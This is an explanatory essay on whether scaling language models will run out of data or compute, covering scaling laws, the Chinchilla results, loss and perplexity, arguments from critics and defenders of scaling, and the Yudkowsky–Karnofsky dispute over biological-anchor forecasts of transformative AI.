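# Will deep learning run out of data or compute, and can scaling studies foresee a new method?

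## How language models are trained and what a limit would mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and research agents run on such models. Instead of writing rules for making these estimates, engineers set up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that changes the numbers to improve the estimates. This technique is called deep learning. In recent years developers have improved models largely by building bigger networks, training them on more text and using more computing power. Text, chips, electricity and money are all finite, and forecasters disagree about whether a shortage of one of them will soon end this growth.

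### How training works

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. A developer gathers a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, the units a model reads and predicts, which are usually words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used 16 billion words from web pages, which came to 23 billion tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that does come next, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make that token more probable. It repeats this across the whole body of text. A model's size is its number of parameters, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion.

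In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer gives the model questions and tasks, and the training procedure rewards good answers and completed work. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the RL stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

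Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). A short rule gives it for pretraining:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues got the six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the network multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. A second pass, backward through the network, works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the rule with a full count for six models and found that the results differed by no more than about 10 percent. Their own model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4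 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, or less than about 170 times Chinchilla's figure, according to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

### Loss and perplexity

Developers score a pretrained model by its loss on text that they kept out of the training set. To calculate the loss, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, meaning the one that actually came next, then reverse the sign and average the results. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it gave each a probability of one half. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of guessing among 10 equally likely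 tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that one of the company's models had reached a loss of about 0.76. This is a perplexity of about 2.1 (e^0.76), which means that the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. Uncertainty varies widely between tokens, because the preceding text makes many of them easy to predict (a closing bracket, the second half of a name) and others hard. Both Pachocki and Kaplan treat loss as a measure of compression, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store it. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 1.1 bits per token.

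A loss figure means little unless the reader knows which text and which tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) were used to measure it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises this problem in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's own code. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, because it had access to OpenAI's test set and used the same tokenizer. Without a shared test set and tokenizer, readers cannot rank two companies' models by their published losses, or compare a loss on computer code with a loss on books and web pages.

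### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, so developers can estimate a large model's loss from small ones before paying to train it. The curve was a power law, which means that each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied the loss by the same factor, 0.95. Such formulas, which researchers fit to experiments with one kind of training method, are called scaling laws.

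Much later work starts from the version of Hoffmann and colleagues. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss added because a model with only N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even when perfectly trained. The data term, B/D^β, is the loss added by training on only D tokens in a limited number of steps. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

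Returns diminish because the exponents are small, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data in the original fit. Ten times the parameters cuts the size term to a little under half, and ten times the tokens cuts the data term to a little over half. Doing both takes a hundred times the compute and roughly halves the distance between the model's loss and E. If the loss is 0.25 above E, the first hundredfold increase in compute removes about 0.12 and the next about 0.06. In the formula, more compute always helps, but each further reduction of the same size takes more of it. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the distance to E is a nearly straight line, so people looking at the same data sometimes describe scaling as steady and sometimes as slowing down.

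The formula can also be used to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. For a given amount of compute, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens, so the penalty for limited size falls while the penalty for limited data rises. The loss is lowest at some size between the extremes, and a model of that size is called compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this size in three ways and concluded that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion. By their main estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, one with 10 billion needs 205 billion, and one with 1 trillion needs 21 trillion. This is the source of the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio is roughly fixed because α and β are nearly equal, so compute almost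 drops out of the expression for the best ratio.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their estimates by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. It scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0. They acknowledged that this was a single comparison at large scale, and their three methods agree less well for very large models. For a trillion-parameter model, the formula with its original constants gives 94 trillion training tokens instead of 21 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, has since re-estimated those constants.

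The rule only tells a developer how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that companies often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run once it has users. A company short of text could instead use fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, though its training would be less efficient. Still, the rule explains why forecasts discuss compute and text together, since it calls for ten times the text when compute grows a hundredfold.

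### Three kinds of limit

Some limits apply to every method. If a news report gives the result of a fair coin toss, no system that has read only the preceding words can predict the result with better than even odds. The irreducible loss, written as E in a scaling law, represents the combined effect of such cases. Physics also limits every method, because any computation takes energy and time. Nobody knows how close present models are to the irreducible loss. Researchers estimate E by extending a curve beyond the models they trained, and OpenAI's Pachocki writes that the inherent unpredictability of the company's test data is unknown. The irreducible loss is also a limit on predicting text, so a system near it may still be able to improve at mathematics or engineering.

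The supply of text, chips, electric power and money limits N and D in practice, though the formula sets no maximum for either. These limits depend on prices and time, and some only delay growth, as when a company must wait for a power plant. A shortage of one input also makes the others less effective. If D stops growing, the data term stays fixed, and enlarging the network can shrink only the size term. The loss then levels off at E plus the data term, which is above E, the floor for every method. Kaplan and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their experiments, where returns fell off when they held either size or data fixed and increased the other.

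Method-bound limits hold for one way of training but may not hold for another. The clearest examples are the exponents in scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that both of theirs were below one half, and urged developers of future models and training approaches to raise them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

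These limits are hard to separate in practice, which causes much of the disagreement among forecasters. Whether there is enough text depends on the training method as well as the supply, because methods differ in how much they extract from each token. A method that let a model learn as much from a tenth of the text would postpone a shortage even if the supply did not grow.

### Running out and diminishing returns

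People who predict the end of scaling may mean that an input will run out or that returns will diminish. An input runs out when developers cannot get more of it at a price they would pay. Returns diminish when developers can get more of it but each addition improves the model less. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The scaling law includes diminishing returns, so it predicts that the loss curve will flatten as compute grows. Only a loss above the predicted curve would show that the law had failed.

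Press coverage confused the two ideas in the fall of 2024, when headlines announced that scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) recounts that companies were reportedly no longer getting sufficient returns from ever larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the following February, seemed to confirm this. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group, told Transformer he thought OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. But GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its predecessor GPT-4o, 0.876 against 0.904, according to figures that IT之家 took from Kaplan's post. The figures show that pretraining was still lowering the loss, though not whether it fell by as much as a scaling law would have predicted. The complaint was therefore about how useful the lower loss was in practice.

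It is uncertain how much a given reduction in loss improves a model's abilities. Pachocki expects that as loss nears its floor, smaller reductions will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If so, gains in ability could grow even as reductions in loss shrink. Pachocki also reports that OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and treats falling loss as the main source of surprising new capabilities. Mowshowitz accepts the observation but doubts that it shows cause and effect, because much else about the models was improving at the same time.

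### What would count as a paradigm shift

Forecasts of a limit often include the exception "unless there is a paradigm shift", which is of little use without a way to identify one. A paradigm shift can be defined as a change of method after which the scaling laws that researchers fitted to the old method no longer predict results. A new method could cause this by changing a constant or an exponent in the law, or by adding an input that the law leaves out.

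One example of a change of constant comes from the refinements that engineers have made since 2017 to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a modern transformer and one without several of these refinements. The modern version needed less compute to reach the same loss, but the two had nearly identical exponents, so the refinements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale tested.

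The transformer's arrival looks more like a change of exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs, the older design the transformer displaced, which process text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so no single correction factor applied to the LSTM's scaling law would have given the transformer's results. The models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the size of the gap at larger scales is an extrapolation.

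Reinforcement learning (RL) is an example of a new input. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues includes parameters and pretraining tokens, but not the compute used for RL or for reasoning at length before answering. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so RL can make a model much more capable without changing that loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began improving faster at about the time developers turned to heavier RL and longer reasoning. These changes came within a few months of one another, so it is hard to attribute the faster improvement to any one of them.

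People disagree on whether a change in the constants counts as a new method. One reason to call it ordinary engineering is that the old law still works after one correction, and the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues measured saved less than a factor of ten altogether. But changes in the constants can add up. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) described better methods as multipliers on a model's parameters and data, which is equivalent to lowering A and B year by year. They estimated that progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth about as much as 22,000 times more compute, though they warned against taking so long an extrapolation at face value. The fit was about as good when they let the exponents change over time instead, so their historical data could not show whether progress had come through the constants or the exponents.

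## The forecast of a limit and the forecast of continued scaling

Some people who forecast a limit expect AI progress as a whole to shrink to small refinements. Others expect only that pretraining ever larger networks on ever more text will stop working. They may still expect fast progress from another method, and some have founded companies to look for one.

### The rising price of each gain

One early argument for a limit is about cost. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) reviewed 1,058 research papers on tasks such as recognizing images and translating text, and compared the systems' error rates with the computing power they used.

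They first worked out a best case for networks with more parameters than training examples, where the number of parameters has to grow along with the data. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it grows as the square of the data. According to statistical theory, the error falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute.

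The published results were much worse than this best case. On ImageNet, a test in which programs identify the objects in photographs, halving the error took about 512 times the compute (2⁹), with an uncertainty range of 128 to about 15,000 times. Projecting such trends forward, Thompson and colleagues estimated that lowering the ImageNet error from 11.5 to 5 percent would cost about $100 billion on the hardware of the time. Another curve fitted the data roughly as well and gave a cost of 10¹⁹ dollars, so the exact figures mean little, but either sum was more than anyone would pay. Thompson and colleagues called for more efficient kinds of deep learning, or for other methods altogether, and did not conclude that progress would stop. They took the gap between the best case and the published results as a sign that large savings might be possible.

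In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers accepts the scaling laws and agrees that bigger models will be better, but argues that cost is the problem. Dettmers is a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for making models run on less hardware. Steady improvement takes exponentially growing resources. For years graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train models, also improved exponentially, so developers' costs rose only about as fast as the gains. Dettmers says performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on features they can add only once, such as storing each number in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. Memory is a further obstacle, because smaller transistors speed up calculation more than they speed up the movement of data across a chip.

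In December 2025, Dettmers therefore estimated that scaling had one or two more years left. Dettmers considers the transformer close to the physical optimum, which would leave little room for the better methods that Thompson and colleagues hoped for. Together, these views come close to a forecast of a general halt, although Dettmers still expects incremental improvements and large benefits from wider use of AI.

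Other estimates contradict the claim about chips. *Slowdown After 2028*, which forecasts a later slowdown, compares two generations of Nvidia systems. The older system cost about $45,000 for 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the newer one costs about $55,000 for two and a half times as many. The price per operation therefore halved in about two years. Both figures are for 16-bit numbers, so a switch to fewer bits cannot explain the gain. Dettmers could reply that the figures measure only arithmetic and omit the movement of data, which may leave part of that capacity unused.

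### A single internet

A developer with unlimited money for chips would still need data to train on. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made this point in December 2024 in a talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The Decoder reported that he spoke of "peak data" and compared text to fossil fuel. According to the transcript in *Pre training Is Dead*, he argued that better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters keep increasing compute, but the data does not grow because there is only one internet, so pretraining "as we know it" will end.

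Sutskever was forecasting the end of a pretraining recipe. In November 2025 he discussed what might come next in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Once text runs out, developers can change the recipe, turn to reinforcement learning or find something else. In Sutskever's history of the field, researchers tried out many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then spent about five years scaling up the one that worked. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, with predictable results. Sutskever argued that the scale is now so large that another hundredfold increase would make models different without transforming everything, and that the field has to go back to research.

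That stock of text has an end, but the argument gives no date for reaching it.

### What scale might leave out

Some forecasters think scaling would disappoint even with ample data and compute, because it improves the wrong thing. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that predicting words more accurately does not amount to understanding them. He also argued that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. Research on models larger than GPT-3 had already found that scaling faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

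As a remedy, Marcus proposed a hybrid of neural networks and symbol manipulation, meaning the explicit variables and rules of ordinary software. One piece of evidence came from a 2021 NetHack contest, played on a video game that generates a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program outscored the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at any intellectual task. On that reading, almost any amount of progress short of AGI is consistent with the forecast. But he went further in the essay, writing that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns.

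Sutskever worries that models generalize poorly, meaning that they struggle to apply what they have learned to new cases. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, while models need vastly more data and still make mistakes that a person would not. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. People also learn mathematics and coding well, although evolution had no time to prepare them for either. Sutskever infers that the brain uses some better learning principle, which machines could use too. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

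A few days later Sutskever softened this. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but something important would still be missing. This is a much weaker forecast than the headlines about the end of scaling suggested.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) and argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Hooker's evidence is that a series of small models outperform much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives two of Hooker's examples: Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms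 BLOOM with 176 billion. Hooker found the same pattern in two years of entries to a public leaderboard.

These comparisons show that size is a poor predictor of quality across models from different years. They are weaker evidence against scaling itself, because a small model trained on far more text may have used much more compute than its size suggests. The newer models also used newer methods, which a developer can apply to a large model too. Showing that scale no longer improves models would require comparing a small and a large model trained in the same way.

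Fortune (2026) reports that Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, aims to build models that learn continuously, without expensive retraining. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion for research. Both founders would gain if the current approach to scaling stopped working, just as OpenAI and Anthropic gain while investors believe in it.

### The case for continued scaling

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical argument for scaling in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build human knowledge into their programs. General methods that relied on search or learning eventually overtook these programs by using more computation. Sutton attributed this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Built-in knowledge may help over the length of a research project, but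 over a longer period far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

Sutton's history is evidence against proposals like Marcus's hybrid. But Sutton was defending general methods that improve with computation, and pretraining on human text is only one candidate for such a method. His argument also assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper, which Dettmers denies.

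The pseudonymous writer Gwern applied a similar idea to neural networks in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis is that networks keep gaining new abilities as they are trained with more data and compute, without anyone designing those abilities in. Gwern's main evidence was GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. Many people, including Gwern, had expected the returns to diminish, but they did not. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled that people had at first scorned GPT-3 for costing so much and improving test scores so modestly, and judged that the hypothesis had held up.

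The scaling hypothesis combines two claims, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that only one is testable. The weak claim is that errors fall along a power law as compute grows, which an experiment could refute. The strong claim is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as errors fall. It does not specify which abilities will appear or when, so no failure can count against it. Forecasts such as Marcus's have a similar weakness when they include no test for "understanding" or "AGI".

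Past results support the weak claim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relation between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, from small research models to systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The report adds that this is a pattern in past data and may break down at larger scales. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren (2026) draws on experience of training models and calls scaling the foundation of the AI industry, but warns that it is harder than it looks.

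Scientists at the leading companies, such as OpenAI's Pachocki, still count on the pattern. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, developers could not efficiently carry out a three-month training run above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the chips would spend too much time passing data to one another. That physical limit is at least 200 times the compute used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

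### Replacing a scarce input

Defenders of scaling respond to forecasts of shortage by arguing that developers replace whatever becomes scarce. The forecaster extends the current mix of inputs until one runs out, but a shortage makes alternatives more valuable, so people look for them.

There are good precedents, including one from before language models that Thompson and colleagues describe. Moving neural networks to GPUs had made them up to about 35 times faster by 2012. From then until 2019, the compute used in leading systems grew about tenfold every year, much faster than chips improved. Developers made up the difference by spending more on chips and running them for longer. A leading image-recognition system in 2012 used two GPUs for less than a week, while one in 2019 used about 1,000 specialized chips for six days.

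More recently, developers have used compute in ways that need less new human text. The main example is RL, and Sutskever told Patel that, judging by social media posts, companies now use more compute for it than for pretraining. Developers also let models reason for longer before answering. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces a chart from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in which scores on a mathematics contest rise steadily with both training compute and the compute used to answer. But the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute, which means that these newer methods also have diminishing returns.

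Substitution also has a limit within any one method, as the scaling law in the previous section shows. Suppose the size term and the data term each add 0.1 to the loss. To bring their sum from 0.2 down to 0.15, a developer who can increase both inputs needs about 6.5 times the compute. A developer with no more text can reach the same loss by making the model 7.7 times larger, so the shortage adds little to the compute needed. But to bring the sum down to 0.1, the first developer needs about 90 times the compute, while the second would need an infinitely large model. A larger model can therefore make up for missing text only when the gain is small. Beyond that, the developer needs a new source of data or a method that learns more from the same text.

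This is why both sides can feel confirmed by the same events. The turn to RL was a substitution that kept progress going, as defenders of scaling had predicted, but it also changed the training recipe, as critics had predicted. Sutskever concedes that it is now unclear whether such changes count as scaling or just a better use of resources.

### The reports of late 2024

The argument spread from specialists to newspapers in fall 2024, with headlines that "scaling is dead." Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay that quotes the remark, describes the new expectation that AI would improve through longer reasoning at the time of answering rather than through bigger models. The essay said it was too early to declare model scaling dead, and later events support that judgment.

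According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-4.5 improved by about as much as scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it anyway. The improvement was apparently not worth the model's cost. The earlier reports were right that developers were changing course and that a larger model could disappoint commercially, but they gave no good reason to think that pretraining had stopped working.

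### Predictions that failed and predictions that held

Forecasts that gave a date for a limit have a poor record. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) repeats an earlier prediction that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Developers have kept training better models since then, though the forecast may have been wrong only about the timing. Thompson and colleagues expected costs to become prohibitive soon. They put the cost of the best image-recognition system of 2020 at about $1 million, and developers have since paid hundreds of times as much to train a single model. They underestimated how much money would be available, but they were right that the old trend could not continue, since nobody has come near spending the $100 billion they projected.

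Marcus's doubts about reasoning look much weaker after OpenAI's results in mathematics. But the models used RL and long reasoning on top of pretraining, so Marcus can still argue that scaling the 2022 methods alone would not have been enough. His call for hybrid systems has held up better than his suggestion that deep learning was hitting a wall, since, as Dubach notes, leading developers are adding classical symbolic tools to their systems.

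Dettmers suggested in late 2025 that meaningful improvements might stop after Google's Gemini. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against this. The forecast of one or two more years of scaling, which runs until December 2027, and Sutskever's forecast of a human-like learner both remain open.

Optimists have also been wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Nautilus pointed out six years later that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Gwern's forecast that larger networks would keep gaining abilities was a minority view in 2020, but six years of larger networks have confirmed it. Those who expected continued improvement have been right more often than those who expected it to stop. That record is weaker evidence about the narrow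 forecast, because developers changed their methods along the way.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

- How much usable text is left, and how far can developers stretch it by repeating it or by adding text that models write? Surveys of the stock and controlled training experiments bear on this.
- Can training compute keep growing several times over each year at a price companies will pay? The answer lies in chip prices, power supply and the time chips spend moving data.
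- Does reinforcement learning produce broad ability, or mainly skill at the tasks developers train on? A test would train a model in some fields and measure it in others.
- Does a scaling law fitted to one method predict the results of another? Researchers can train both across a range of sizes and compare the curves.
- How much past progress came from better methods, and did those methods need large amounts of compute to work? Retraining old and new designs at several scales would help to separate the two.
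- Is pretraining loss now falling more slowly or faster than earlier trends implied? Developers can measure this on a fixed set of text.
- When experts announced limits in the past, how often did a new method overturn them, and could anyone have seen it coming from studies of the old one?

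## The argument that studies of known methods cannot rule out a new one

Scaling studies describe methods that researchers have already tried. The method that matters most in ten years may be one that nobody has thought of, so some critics doubt that such studies can show whether AI progress has a limit. Their argument runs as follows:

- A scaling study measures how particular training methods respond to more parameters, data or compute.
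- Its findings hold for those methods and, less certainly, for close relatives of them.
- The untried methods are numerous, and the tried ones are not a random sample of the whole.
- Therefore a scaling study sets no limit on how well an untried method could perform.

The third premise answers the objection that known methods can serve as a sample of all possible methods. A pollster can learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand chosen at random. If researchers had drawn a hundred training methods at random and all of them had reached the same limit, better methods would probably be rare. But researchers tried methods that ran well on the chips they had and methods that resembled earlier successes. The conclusion does not cover limits that hold for every method, such as the irreducible loss.

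### Rutherford and atomic energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, made a famous mistake of this kind. He told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine." He had good evidence. Physicists in his laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each hit released far more energy than the proton had carried. But nearly all the protons missed, so the whole process used more energy than it produced.

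Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of another method. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before, has no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the reaction that made this possible, the splitting of uranium, and the first reactor ran in Chicago four years later. Rutherford was right about proton beams but wrong to extend the result to every possible method.

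The story is well known because Rutherford turned out to be wrong, so it doesn't show how often such dismissals fail. In 1989 most physicists dismissed cold fusion, the claim that a tabletop cell could produce nuclear energy, and no new method has since made it work. The story also doesn't show that forecasters in 1933 should have expected atomic power soon. Anyone who predicted none within five years was correct, and even Szilard did not know which element would work. Physicists also had a specific reason to look for energy inside the atom, since radium had been giving off heat for as long as they had studied it. They could not have worked out where to look just from knowing that unknown methods exist.

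### From "no limit" to "little weight"

The argument supports only the weak conclusion that a study of known methods cannot rule out a new one. Critics often go further and conclude that forecasts based on scaling studies deserve little weight. To support that much stronger conclusion, they also need to estimate how likely a new method is to arrive in time and how much difference it would make.

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability P that AI will reach some level by a given year:

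P = (1 − p)K + pU

Here p is the probability that a better method arrives in time to matter, K is the probability of reaching the level with known methods, and U is the probability of reaching it if the better method arrives. Scaling studies help estimate K, and the weak conclusion is that they cannot provide U. The strong conclusion requires a large p and a U well above K. If K is 0.3 and U is 0.6, a p of 0.1 raises the forecast only from 0.30 to 0.33, while a p of 0.8 raises it to 0.54.

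The uncertainty is also lopsided, because developers can keep the old method if the new one is worse. U should therefore not be lower than K, and P should not be lower either. A forecaster who knows that existing methods would reach some level by 2050 can roughly estimate the latest date for reaching it, but not the earliest.

### Yudkowsky against the biological anchors

The argument's best-known use came in a dispute about transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky defines in *Forecasting Transformative AI* as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future." In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped lead, circulated a long draft report on when it would arrive. Cotra treated compute as the key bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. The report started from biological quantities, or "anchors," such as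 the computation a human brain performs or the total that animal brains performed over evolution. Cotra used the human brain's computation to estimate how many parameters a comparable network would need and how many examples it would take to train, and these two numbers gave the training compute. Trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms then gave the year in which some project could afford it. The report put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022) by the blogger Scott Alexander.

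Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters. One of them is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. The hardware arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first of these, and Yudkowsky thinks the same was true of Cotra.

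Yudkowsky compares the method to a forecast based on energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the figure is useless for forecasting AI, and Yudkowsky expects the same of computation.

Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the compute needed for a given result halves every two or three years. Yudkowsky argued that a steady rate like this could not represent a change of method. If AGI took until 2040, its builders would get there "via some route that you don't know how to take." When he applied the assumption to past results, it seemed to imply that someone using only pre-transformer methods could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the compute, and that someone using 2006 methods could have played professional-level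 Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. The first figure looks too low, since the LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained needed far more than twice the compute of transformers. The second looks even less plausible, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep.

The dialogue also describes the 2007 leader in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The entry averaged the output of 107 models. A modern engineer would train one large network instead, but in 2007 there was no standard way to turn much more computing power into better results. A scaling study of that year's neural networks would have correctly found that those networks improved little with more computing power.

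### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra had never assumed AI would come from present methods. Once a project can afford one brute-force route, someone may take that route or any cheaper one, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when AI arrives. Cotra had made the same point in her report, warning that the model probably gave too high a chance for 2025, when a lack of data or regulatory approval might delay projects, and too low a chance for 2075, by which time someone would probably have found an entirely different path. In another essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method and still finds it useful.

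An upper bound of this kind holds only if the known route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it did. He guessed that the GPT design would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design would probably work with decades of further innovation. So they disagreed about K, the chance that known methods are enough, as well as about new methods. Yudkowsky also conceded in the dialogue that it was awkward to call Cotra's date too late while denying that it was an upper bound. He settled on two separate claims, that the biological estimate gave almost no information about timing and that his own view of AI happened to imply an earlier date.

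As for p, Karnofsky saw no reason to be confident of a new paradigm by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs, and neural networks had been a serious contender for much longer. Changes of approach may have been more common before 2012 because less was working. He would also have taken seriously a forecast based on watts if AI had improved steadily as its power use rose and had matched insects' abilities at about an insect's power use. Computation came much closer than power use to meeting that test.

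### What happened to the forecast

Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra's median of 2052 now seems about twenty years too late to him, which he attributes to errors in the model's estimates rather than to a surprise method. The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Relying mainly on one paper about image recognition, Cotra had expected efficiency to grow by about 30 percent a year, but it grew by about 200 percent. With smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, the difference compounds to more than 200-fold. When John Crox put the corrected figures into a later version of the model, the result was 2030.

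Alexander sees no paradigm shift since 2020 of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, although he notes a break in 2024, when models began reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI's pretraining loss has kept falling well past GPT-4, which also counts against the guess that the 2021 design would level off, though later models don't follow that design exactly. So Karnofsky was more accurate about how far known methods would go.

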